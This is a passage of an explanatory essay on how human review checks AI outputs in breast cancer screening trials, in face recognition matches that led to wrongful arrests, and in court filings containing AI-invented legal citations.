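The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given both arms nearly the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI-supported arm and 355 in the control arm. The AI-supported arm had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so 65 have no counterpart in the control arm so far.

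Some of the extra cancers may be due to chance. Others may be slow-growing cancers of the kind that radiologists in the control arm missed and will find at the next round, in which case the software led to an earlier diagnosis. The rest may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the women in their lifetimes, which leads to needless treatment.

The concern about overdiagnosis is greatest for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Radiologists found 68 of these with the software and 45 without it. About half of the increase was in the highest grade and none was in the lowest, where harmless cases would be most likely. The other extra cancers were invasive and mostly small, without spread to the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), takes this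 as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The grades seem to be better evidence for that view than the sizes, because small tumours that have not spread would be expected in either case.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figure, since every harmless cancer found counts as a detection. If the 76 extra detections had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about 70% of the measured gain. The next screening round should help show whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis. If the software only brought diagnoses forward, the control arm should catch up. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto of plans to study that round (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, 2026).

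### One trial of several changes at once

Radiologists in the AI-supported arm read most mammograms alone and knew it, saw a risk score and marks on the image, and had a default of recall for the top 1% of scores. The trial compared this whole package with ordinary double reading. The marks might have produced all the extra detections, while the sorting saved time but led readers to miss a few cancers. Or the sorting might have made readers more attentive to images scored 10. A low score might also have made a lone reader careless, which researchers study more directly by giving readers deliberately wrong advice.

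The researchers would have needed more arms to separate the effects, such as one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks visible. Instead of adding an arm, Lång's team is running the same software on the control arm's images to compare how radiologists in the two arms dealt with mammograms of similar risk. This could show whether readers with the software had fewer false positives among low-scoring mammograms and fewer misses among high-scoring ones, but it would not separate the effect of a mark on the image from the effect of the score beside it.

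The results also come from one version of one product at four sites in one region. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI-supported screening. Lång says the bar to getting started is "rather low" because, in principle, a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems.

In a Scottish evaluation at the health service in Aberdeen, images from 4,992 of 17,421 women never reached the software because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that this skewed the results, and two radiologists were reading every mammogram anyway. A clinic that had given up most of its second readings would need a rule for images that arrive without a score.

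### Where to put the cut-off

Region Skåne defined the upper tier by its size, about 10% of mammograms, and its registration gives no limit on how many cancers could fall into the lower tier. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a similar approach in a simulation by Dahlblom, where the cut-off was a score that would exclude about half of the examinations from reading. Setting a threshold this way makes the reduction in work predictable, but the number of missed cancers has to be found out afterwards.

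A lower cut-off sends more mammograms to two readers. Balta and colleagues simulated using one reader for scores of 1 to 7 and two for higher scores. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, reports that this reduced workload by 32.6% without missing any screen-detected cancers. A Norwegian trial with a planned 150,000 participants now uses the same cut-off. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, mammograms scoring above 9.8 also go to a consensus meeting, whatever the readers thought. If each score covered a tenth of mammograms, the Norwegian rule would need 1,300 readings per thousand women, compared with 1,100 under the Swedish rule and 2,000 for double reading. The 200 additional readings compared with the Swedish rule would all be second readings of mammograms scored 8 or 9.

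A clinic could also save work by leaving the examinations with the lowest scores unread. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues estimated the downside of doing so in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), using 2,652 examinations from earlier reading experiments, including 653 that showed cancer.

| Rule | Reduction in workload | Cancers that no radiologist would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
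| One reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 44% | None | MASAI trial |
| One reader for scores 1–7, two for 8–10 | 33% | None | Simulation by Balta and colleagues |
| No reader for scores 1–2 | 17% | 1% | Simulation by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues |
| No reader for scores 1–5 | 47% | 7% | Simulation by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues |

The first and last rows save almost the same amount of work, because reading nearly every case once takes about as much work as reading half of them twice. Under the first rule, a person still has a chance to notice what the software missed. The comparison is rough, because the simulations used an older version of the software and an artificial mix of cases, but it is a good reason to reduce second readings before removing first readings.

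The same cut-off can also give different results when the software or the images change. Transpara version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, while the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's system in the British health service, where scores on live images had shifted from those in the historical data and the threshold needed recalibration. In Aberdeen, the vendor advised recalibrating before the start, but lack of time and the approval process prevented it. The software then flagged 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. A clinic that keeps "score 10" as its rule through such changes may end up with a different screening procedure from the one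 it approved.

### Images that nobody reads

In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a strategy in which software cleared the mammograms it scored as low risk and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) that among 31,301 women, the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer detected, which many women might accept. Detection rates cannot show how many cancers were in the mammograms that no radiologist read, and the report gives no figures for interval cancers.

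The largest study of the idea, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers, tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists still read every examination, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if the tagged ones had gone unread. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and the recall rate 15% lower.

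Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers found in the study came from examinations tagged normal, but this count excludes cancers that radiologists missed. The researchers did not yet have the data on interval cancers that would show how many there were. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per thousand tagged examinations when at least one reader used the AI software, and 0.23 when neither did. Readers who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, as they spent a median of 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 on those with no tag or alert. However, the numbers are small, and the study did not assign examinations to the two groups at random.

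That last difficulty affects the whole study, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used Vara's viewer to read the images tagged normal and another program for the rest, partly because Vara's at first could not enlarge all four views together. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and correct for this habit statistically. The detection rate was 8% higher with the software before the correction and 17.6% higher after it. The recall rate was also higher before the correction, but slightly lower after it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar answers, but conclusions that depend this much on an adjustment are weaker than those of a randomised trial.

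### Asking the radiologist to look again

The German software had a second function, which ran after the radiologist's decision. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks. If she judged it normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her the area in question and in effect held the reading until she confirmed or changed her decision. Her first opinion was therefore independent of the software, which is an advantage over the Swedish arrangement, where readers saw the software's marks as they worked.

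Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. The second looks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. Some might have reached a consensus meeting anyway, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

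The Aberdeen evaluation gives a cleaner count of the cancers that two readers miss. The software's results stayed hidden until both radiologists had finished and any disagreement between them was resolved. The software then flagged 1,345 of 10,889 mammograms that they had passed. Reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Radiologists had already discussed four of those 11 cases and decided not to recall the women.

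That is one cancer for every 122 reviews, a much lower yield than in Germany. The Scottish threshold was far lower, and the images had already passed two readers instead of one. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds, however, and in over half of the dismissed cases the reviewers could see from earlier mammograms that nothing notable had changed. The software also ran in the background as a possible replacement for some second readings. Assuming that readers would behave as before, de Vries and colleagues calculated that combining this replacement with the extra reviews could cut the number of readings by up to 31% and still find all the extra cancers, but nobody has worked this way yet.

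Rereading a mammogram cannot find a tumour that isn't visible on it. The ScreenTrustMRI study, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024), used the AI score to select women for a trial of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The researchers invited women whose scores were in the top 6.9% but whose mammograms had been judged normal by radiologists, and randomly assigned participants to MRI or no further scan. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers, including interval cancers, within 27 months of screening.

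## Face recognition in policing: matches that need separate evidence

The ScreenTrustMRI researchers followed up a high score with a different kind of scan, but police in Detroit followed up a face recognition match with the same security video that had supplied the image for the search. The software had flagged Robert Williams as a possible suspect in a shoplifting case, and police asked a woman to compare his photo with the video. She picked him, and in January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He was not the man in the video. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the ACLU, which represented him, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match.

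### From 486 candidates to one name

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store. Detroit's police later sent three stills from video of the theft to the Michigan State Police, who could search about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photos. King (2023), a computer scientist hired by Williams's lawyers, traces what happened next in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*.

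Face recognition software converts a face into a *template*, a mathematical description of its features, and scores its similarity to each template in the database. The score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person. An operator can set a minimum score for candidates or request a fixed number of them. Michigan's system ran two matching programs, each of which returned either 243 candidates or none, and in this case both returned 243.

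One program ranked an expired licence photo of Williams ninth. Neither program listed his current licence photo, which was also in the database. The state police also searched an FBI system, which returned no candidates. King thinks the second program, which dated from about 2011, was unlikely to work well on such a poor image, so its failure to list Williams proves little. The first program's omission of his current photo should have worried people more, because the program had rated one photo of Williams as similar enough to the thief to list and another as not similar enough.

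An analyst chose Williams from the lists after comparing facial features by eye. She rated the image "poor" and recorded the hairline, eyebrows, ears and jawline as obstructed or not visible. Her supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. King estimates that the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35 pixels. He argues that police should use a mechanical check of image quality to keep unsuitable pictures out of the software.

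In July 2019 a Detroit detective had a colleague show six photos to a security contractor for the store, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate issued a warrant. According to the ACLU, the detective's application left out facts that would have shown how unreliable the match and the line-up were. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Days later the detective concluded that he had the wrong man.

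### How a possible match becomes a suspect

The state police report carried a warning in bold letters that the result was only a lead. The contractor's choice turned the lead into a positive identification, which became grounds for arrest in the warrant. No one had found out where Williams was on the day of the theft.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation based largely on police and court records, quotes a police report that called an uncorroborated face recognition result a "100% match". In St. Louis, the complaint against Christopher Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". That wording omits who or what identified him, so a judge who reads it has no reason to ask how reliable the method was.

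More information about a claim's origin can be lost when the claim moves between offices. The ACLU of Georgia describes how a bank investigator told police in two counties that a suspect was "recognized" as a woman from Oklahoma, "a suspect in" an earlier investigation in Maryland's Montgomery County. The detectives had only the face recognition lead and their own comparison of the photos, but the investigator's wording made it sound as if the woman had a history with the police. Police can also omit the other candidates the software returned, as they did in the affidavit for an Ohio murder case covered by Biometric Update.

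Once an officer treats a match as settled, evidence against it may not change the officer's mind. In 2023, a face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents in his own name, but according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's licensing department. Killinger's complaint states that the officer conceded in January 2026 testimony that the arrest had required corroboration and that there was none.

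### Searching ten million faces

Searches of large databases produce false matches even when the software is good. Suppose a database holds one photo each of ten million people, and the operator sets a threshold that one innocent person in a million exceeds. An average search then returns ten innocent people. Suppose also that the offender has an even chance of being in the database, and that the software finds him nine times out of ten if he is. Searches then return an average of 0.45 offenders and ten innocent people, so a name drawn at random from their combined results has about a 4% chance of being the offender's.

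These numbers are illustrative. A blurred image would make them worse, and a skilled analyst could do better than a random draw. A smaller database returns fewer innocent people but is also less likely to contain the offender. The St. Louis system has more than 250,000 mug shots, which at the same error rate would produce an average of 0.25 innocent candidates. If there were still a 50% chance that it contained the offender, about 64% of the names returned would be right. At 5%, only about 15% would be.

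When the offender is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. A system with a threshold will sometimes return an empty list in that case, which warns investigators that the offender may not be in the database. Systems that return a fixed number of names don't provide this warning. King quotes NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, as saying that such systems have a false positive rate of 100%, because a search for somebody who is not in the database still yields candidates.

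### Why the line-up repeats the match

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion by placing the suspect among *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent, so that a witness who is guessing will usually pick one of them. This protects an innocent suspect only if he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. Face recognition breaks that condition because the software picks him out of millions of photos for his resemblance to the offender. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police who put such a match into a line-up may in effect trick the witness: "Of course they're going to pick him."

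In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, Kovera (2023), a psychologist who also wrote for Williams's side, describes an experiment that helps estimate the size of the problem. Participants looked at a live person and ten photos at the same time. When that person's photo was among the ten, 67% picked it, and when it was not, 38% still picked somebody.

In a fair line-up of ten, those mistaken choices would be spread evenly, and an innocent suspect would attract about 3.8% of witnesses. If he looks so much like the offender that he attracts all the mistaken choices, the figure is 38%. For a name from the ten-million search, a positive identification in the fair line-up would raise the chance that the suspect is the offender from 4% to about 44%. In the line-up with the lookalike, the chance would rise only to about 7%, though the witness would sound equally sure.

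Suppose detectives check phone records instead. If the offender's phone was certainly near the shop, and only one in a thousand innocent candidates had a phone there, a suspect whose phone was there would have about a 98% chance of being the offender. The gain is large because a phone's location does not depend on its owner's face. Satellites and radars gave American missile officers a useful cross-check for a similar reason. In Detroit, however, the software, the analyst, her supervisor and the contractor all relied on the same video.

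The contractor was also a poor witness by ordinary standards. She looked at the photos with a still from the video beside her. The lead detective, who had told her about the face recognition result, stayed in the room. She took seven minutes, whereas accurate witnesses in the studies Kovera cites usually decide within seconds. Detroit settled the case, so no jury considered Kovera's report or King's.

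A victim who remembers the offender is a better witness than someone who has seen only the video, but mainly for ruling people out. A man who resembles a blurred still may not look much like the real offender, so a victim who rejects his photo adds new information, while one who picks it may only be confirming the resemblance. The St. Louis police disregarded a rejection and relied on a later pick. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury from the attack, first put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

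### The police case for a lead

The same arithmetic explains why detectives value the tool. Before the search in the example, they had no name. Afterwards they have a short list, and one name in about 23 is right. That is far too weak to justify an arrest, but it is well worth an afternoon of checking alibis and phone records. A wrong lead does little harm if the detective checks it before doing anything that affects the person.

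Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators added location data and social media posts to the matches, and the inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions. The software has also improved greatly. King reports that the best programs were up to 99.99% accurate in NIST tests with 12 million mug shots under ideal conditions. But a policing researcher told the Post that nobody has independently tested the software as police normally use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

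Few wrongful arrests are known, as supporters can point out, but the number that never came to light is unknown, and so is the number of searches. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, counted at least 16 wrongful arrests in 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Clearview AI, one of the main suppliers, has told investors that 3,100 American police departments use its software. In early 2025 only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose that they had used face recognition.

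The errors are also spread unevenly by race. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count of wrongful arrests were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men.

### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press, and to treat face recognition matches as leads, which is how police describe them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms, which the court can enforce for four years, until June 2028. Many of the new rules address a particular failure in the Williams case.

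| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police used the software to look for a shoplifter | Searches only for home invasion in the first degree and violent crimes such as robbery |
| The analyst rated the image "poor" and carried on | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and report anything that makes a result less reliable |
| His current licence photo did not come up | The report must state how many other photos of the person are in the database and when they were taken |
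| The match was the only reason for the line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| The contractor had seen only the video | Only people who saw the offender in person can take part |
| The detective mentioned the match and stayed in the room | Officers may not mention it, and somebody who does not know who the suspect is shows the photos one at a time |
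| The warrant application left out the weaknesses | The report and its printed warnings must accompany the application |

Under the central rule, police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up. They also need independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data, and written approval from two commanding officers. The judge now receives the match with its warning, and if prosecutors bring charges, they receive the report as well.

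Under another rule, the line-up cannot include the photo that the software returned. This would achieve little by itself, because a different photo of the same man still shows someone the software chose for his face. The main safeguard is the requirement of separate evidence. Detroit's rules also tell officers to avoid using other people from the candidate list as fillers, because even somebody who knew the suspect might struggle to tell him from them. Such fillers could make the line-up fairer, though, since they too resemble the offender.

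The city also promised to train its officers, with more detailed courses for investigators who use the software. Within 180 days, the department's civil rights division had to audit the arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found a case that rested only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, it had to notify the prosecutor. An audit like this can find mistakes that the original reviewers missed, but only where a record of the search survives.

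### Departments that skipped the evidence

Many departments already had a rule against relying on a match. The Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Reporters found that 15 of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

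These 23 departments are not a random sample, so the figure of nearly two-thirds cannot be applied to the whole country. The count includes any department that did this at least once, so it gives no rate per arrest. It does show that a written rule is not enough when nobody checks that officers follow it. Some departments denied arresting people on AI results alone but gave the Post no details or documents to support this.

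The investigation also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time. According to the Washington Examiner's summary, *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests*, police did not check alibis in six cases, relied on problematic witness statements in six, failed to collect other evidence in five and ignored contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Most of these checks are routine police work and require no knowledge of face recognition.

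One of the 15 departments was in Florence, Kentucky, where police had arrested four people this way. One pleaded guilty to theft, so a match without corroboration can be correct. The local prosecutor told the Post that he trusted officers to use "common sense and available methods".

### New lawsuits and an open legal question

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence's police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and ruled that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. The decision does not settle what the detective did.

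Two other suits filed in 2026 make similar allegations. Robert Dillon spent a night in jail on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, in a city he says he had never visited. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his claim that the officer treated a possible match as nearly certain and left out evidence that would have cleared him.

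Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Her complaint says that police in Fargo ran the photo from a fraudulent identity card through Clearview's software and presented the match as a positive identification. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In March 2026, Fargo officials admitted investigative errors. If her account is right, the two departments had the same match but required different evidence before acting on it.

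The Kentucky ruling leaves open whether a line-up built on a match counts as corroboration. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Woodruff, a woman Detroit police had arrested over a carjacking. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that police had put her in a line-up after a face recognition search and the victim had picked her. The judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked sufficient grounds to arrest her. Under the settlement with Williams, Detroit's officers could no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up identification that followed it.

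Maryland has a similar gap. Its 2024 law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" beyond a match. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that a line-up cannot meet this requirement, since a wrongly matched person will often look enough like the offender to mislead the witness too.

### A second person with the same picture

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act takes another approach to *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators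 can therefore exempt the police, even though a police mistake can put somebody in jail.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For searches of recorded images, Article 26(10) of the Act separately bars police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person. This is closer to Detroit's rule, although it does not specify what other evidence is sufficient.

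Two people at the Michigan State Police reviewed the Williams match. The second took at most four minutes and agreed with the first. Detroit police later adopted a policy requiring three sign-offs, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, and that policy was in force when they arrested Woodruff in 2023. The 2024 rules still require two examiners and a supervisor to approve each lead, but the first examiner brings a chosen candidate to the second, so the second knows which answer to expect.

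A second examiner can catch a careless comparison or an overlooked scar. But if both examiners see the same blurred picture beside the same lookalike, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the earlier calculation for two reviewers with shared blind spots applies. Showing them a score or ranking could make a shared mistake more likely. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to accept false matches at the top of a computer's list.

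Authorities could reduce the problem by interpreting the word "separately" in Article 14(5) strictly. They could give the second examiner the original image and several candidates, without scores or any sign of the first examiner's choice. Agreement would then be less likely to result from deference, but both examiners could still be misled by the same resemblance. Checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime would add more than a second comparison because it does not rely on the face.

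Even a correct identification can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2024 Miami police used face recognition to identify Jason Vernau from a bank's security video and jailed him for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. He was the man in the video, so two careful examiners would probably have confirmed the match. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500.

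## Court filings: the lawyer's signature as the check

A judge who doubts a citation in a legal brief can look up the case, because the citation gives its name and where to find it. Police in Miami, by contrast, could not tell from the video that the bank had sent the wrong clip. Few machine assertions are as easy to check against independent evidence as a citation, and American courts leave that checking to the person who signs the brief.

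Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them. People who represent themselves certify the same thing. The signature is a human gate, but the signer wants the claims to pass, and nobody at the court checks the certification when the document arrives. A judge who later finds it false can impose a fine, order the signer to pay the other side's legal fees or refer a lawyer for discipline.

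The first well-known failure came in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six invented cases, while *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports nine. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers produced what looked like copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the cases after the challenge.

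### Counting the failures that courts noticed

MPR News (2025) reported that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 206 cases worldwide by July 2025. His database held 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by an average of about five cases a day after May, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

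With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Some entries record only a warning. Vaquill counts 885 American entries that concern people without a lawyer and 587 that involve lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyer entries record a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar, and the median amount is $3,000.

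Appeals courts also penalise lawyers for citing invented law. Rule 11 does not cover appeals, so these courts rely on their own rules and on their inherent power to punish abuse of the court. On 18 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She blamed inaccurate online case summaries, but the judges searched the summaries on the websites she named and found none of the quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had checked none of it.

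The Fifth Circuit's list of 21 errors contains no invented case. The lawyer had attributed 15 of the quotations to real decisions and one to her opponent's brief. If she had checked only the case names, she would have found nothing wrong. Elrod writes that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognise than a fake case.

On 13 March the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over three appeals arising from a dispute at a town's fireworks show. It also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, excluding possible typing errors. The lawyers refused to say whether they had used AI, and the court made no finding about it. Bush wrote that the fines were this large because the misconduct ran through three cases and smaller fines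 had "plainly been inadequate".

### A policy of meticulous review

Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, had a written AI policy when it challenged a $24 million verdict in Chicago in March 2025. The jury had found that lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment had caused permanent brain damage in two children. The firm's motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a nonexistent case in which a court had supposedly allowed the kind of evidence that the trial judge had restricted. Cushing (2025), the trial judge's sanctions order in *Jordan v. CHA*, traces how the citation reached the court.

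Danielle Malaty, a partner, had used ChatGPT for research and drafting without checking the cases. She knew that chatbots could hallucinate but said she had not realised that they could invent case names and publication details. She gave her drafts to another partner and expected him and two others, including the lead lawyer, Larry Mason, to review them. Mason read the final version for typing errors and mistakes about the trial. He told the judge that nobody had expected him to check about 58 cases, and that he had relied on the firm's appeals specialist for the law. His assistant filed such documents from a template that already contained Mason's electronic signature.

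Until 12 March the firm banned AI unless its IT department and leadership approved it. The new policy required any lawyer who used AI to "meticulously review" the output. Malaty's motion went to court five days later. Two earlier filings in the same case, made under the ban, also contained false citations or quotations. In July, Mason was still telling the judge that the firm prohibited AI and that he'd had no reason to suspect its use.

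The policy, as Cushing describes it, placed the whole duty on the person who had used the tool. It did not define a meticulous review, require a record of which cases somebody had opened, or require the drafter to tell the next reader which passages came from a chatbot. Each partner could therefore assume that another had read the cases. Mason had the skill and authority to stop the motion, and could have done so without knowing about the chatbot. If the firm had required somebody to open every cited case before filing, that person would have discovered that *Mack* did not exist.

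The firm also did not respond effectively once it knew of a fake. The children's lawyers reported in May that they could not find *Mack*. The firm apologised for one improper citation, and Mason repeated in July that only one case was at issue. The children's lawyers then identified 14 places where the motion misrepresented real cases. According to the motion, the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut in damages in a case where it had refused to reduce a $12 million award.

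Cushing considered the conduct after the discovery the most serious part. He ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 but did not sanction Malaty, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Malaty had argued that the state's version of Rule 11 did not apply to her because she had not signed the filing. A day before the July hearing, another judge had fined her $10 for about 12 invalid citations in a different case.

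A ban on using AI for research failed at another Illinois firm. Its lawyer did not review the citations because he saw nothing "wrong" with them, according to a list of court decisions kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. More signatures do not necessarily help either. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge penalised several lawyers for signing faulty briefs for the same side.

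### Three questions about a citation

A thorough check must establish whether the case exists, whether the quotation appears in it and whether it supports the point. One citation from the Sixth Circuit's list shows why each question needs its own check. The Tennessee lawyers cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as a 2022 decision in volume 29 of the Federal Reporter, at page 647. That page is part of another court's decision about unfair competition. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case called *Jones v. Hamilton County*, but in 2023 and in an unpublished opinion.

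A mechanical check that compares the name, volume, page, court and year would reject this citation, but one that searches only for the name might accept it. The real *Jones* supports the brief's point about how appeals judges review penalties under a particular statute. The lawyers also cited it for the claim that the statute doesn't apply to people without a lawyer, but *Jones* contains no such ruling and upheld a penalty under that statute. Somebody has to read the case to find that it supports only the first point.

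Software can also search an opinion for quoted words. It has to allow for changes marked with brackets and ellipses, and pass near matches to a person. Lawyers in both the Fifth and Sixth Circuit appeals attributed invented quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision about legal fees. A search of that opinion would have exposed seven of them. A match doesn't show that the quoted words state the court's view, because they may come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of a losing argument.

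The mechanical check has to use the published opinions, since a second language model may repeat or add errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which AI research tools built for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they retrieve documents before answering. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used one of these products, according to Vaquill. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, but a citation it cannot find may still be real, so a failed lookup should lead to a hold while somebody searches elsewhere.

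### One brief, checked in grades

A hypothetical brief cites 58 cases, as the Chicago motion did, and contains 30 quotations. The result depends mainly on eight of the cases, and the other 50 support routine points. The table gives illustrative times for people doing all the work by hand.

| Check | Applies to | Who can do it | Time | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name, volume, page, court and year match a real case | All 58 cases | Software or an assistant | 1 minute each | Hold the citation and search other sources |
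| The quoted words appear in the opinion | All 30 quotations | Software, with a person for near matches | 1 minute each | Correct or remove the quotation |
| The cited page supports the sentence | 50 routine cases | A lawyer who did not write the passage | 5 minutes each | Find another case or change the sentence |
| The whole opinion supports the argument, and no later decision has overturned it | 8 central cases | The lawyer who signs | 45 minutes each | Reconsider the argument |

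The first two checks take about an hour and a half, or much less with software, and the reading takes about ten hours. *Mack* belonged among the central cases under this sorting rule because it concerned the main dispute over evidence at the trial. Mason first described it to the judge as "just an extra" and then agreed that the issue was very important. A firm should therefore choose the central cases before filing, by asking which arguments would fail without them.

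One confirmed fake citation should move the drafter's other citations into the strictest verification tier. Under that rule, Goldberg Segalla would have looked for the other errors in May, before its opponents did. The lawyer must also reconsider the sentence that the fake citation supported. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had been cited to support. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a coverup.

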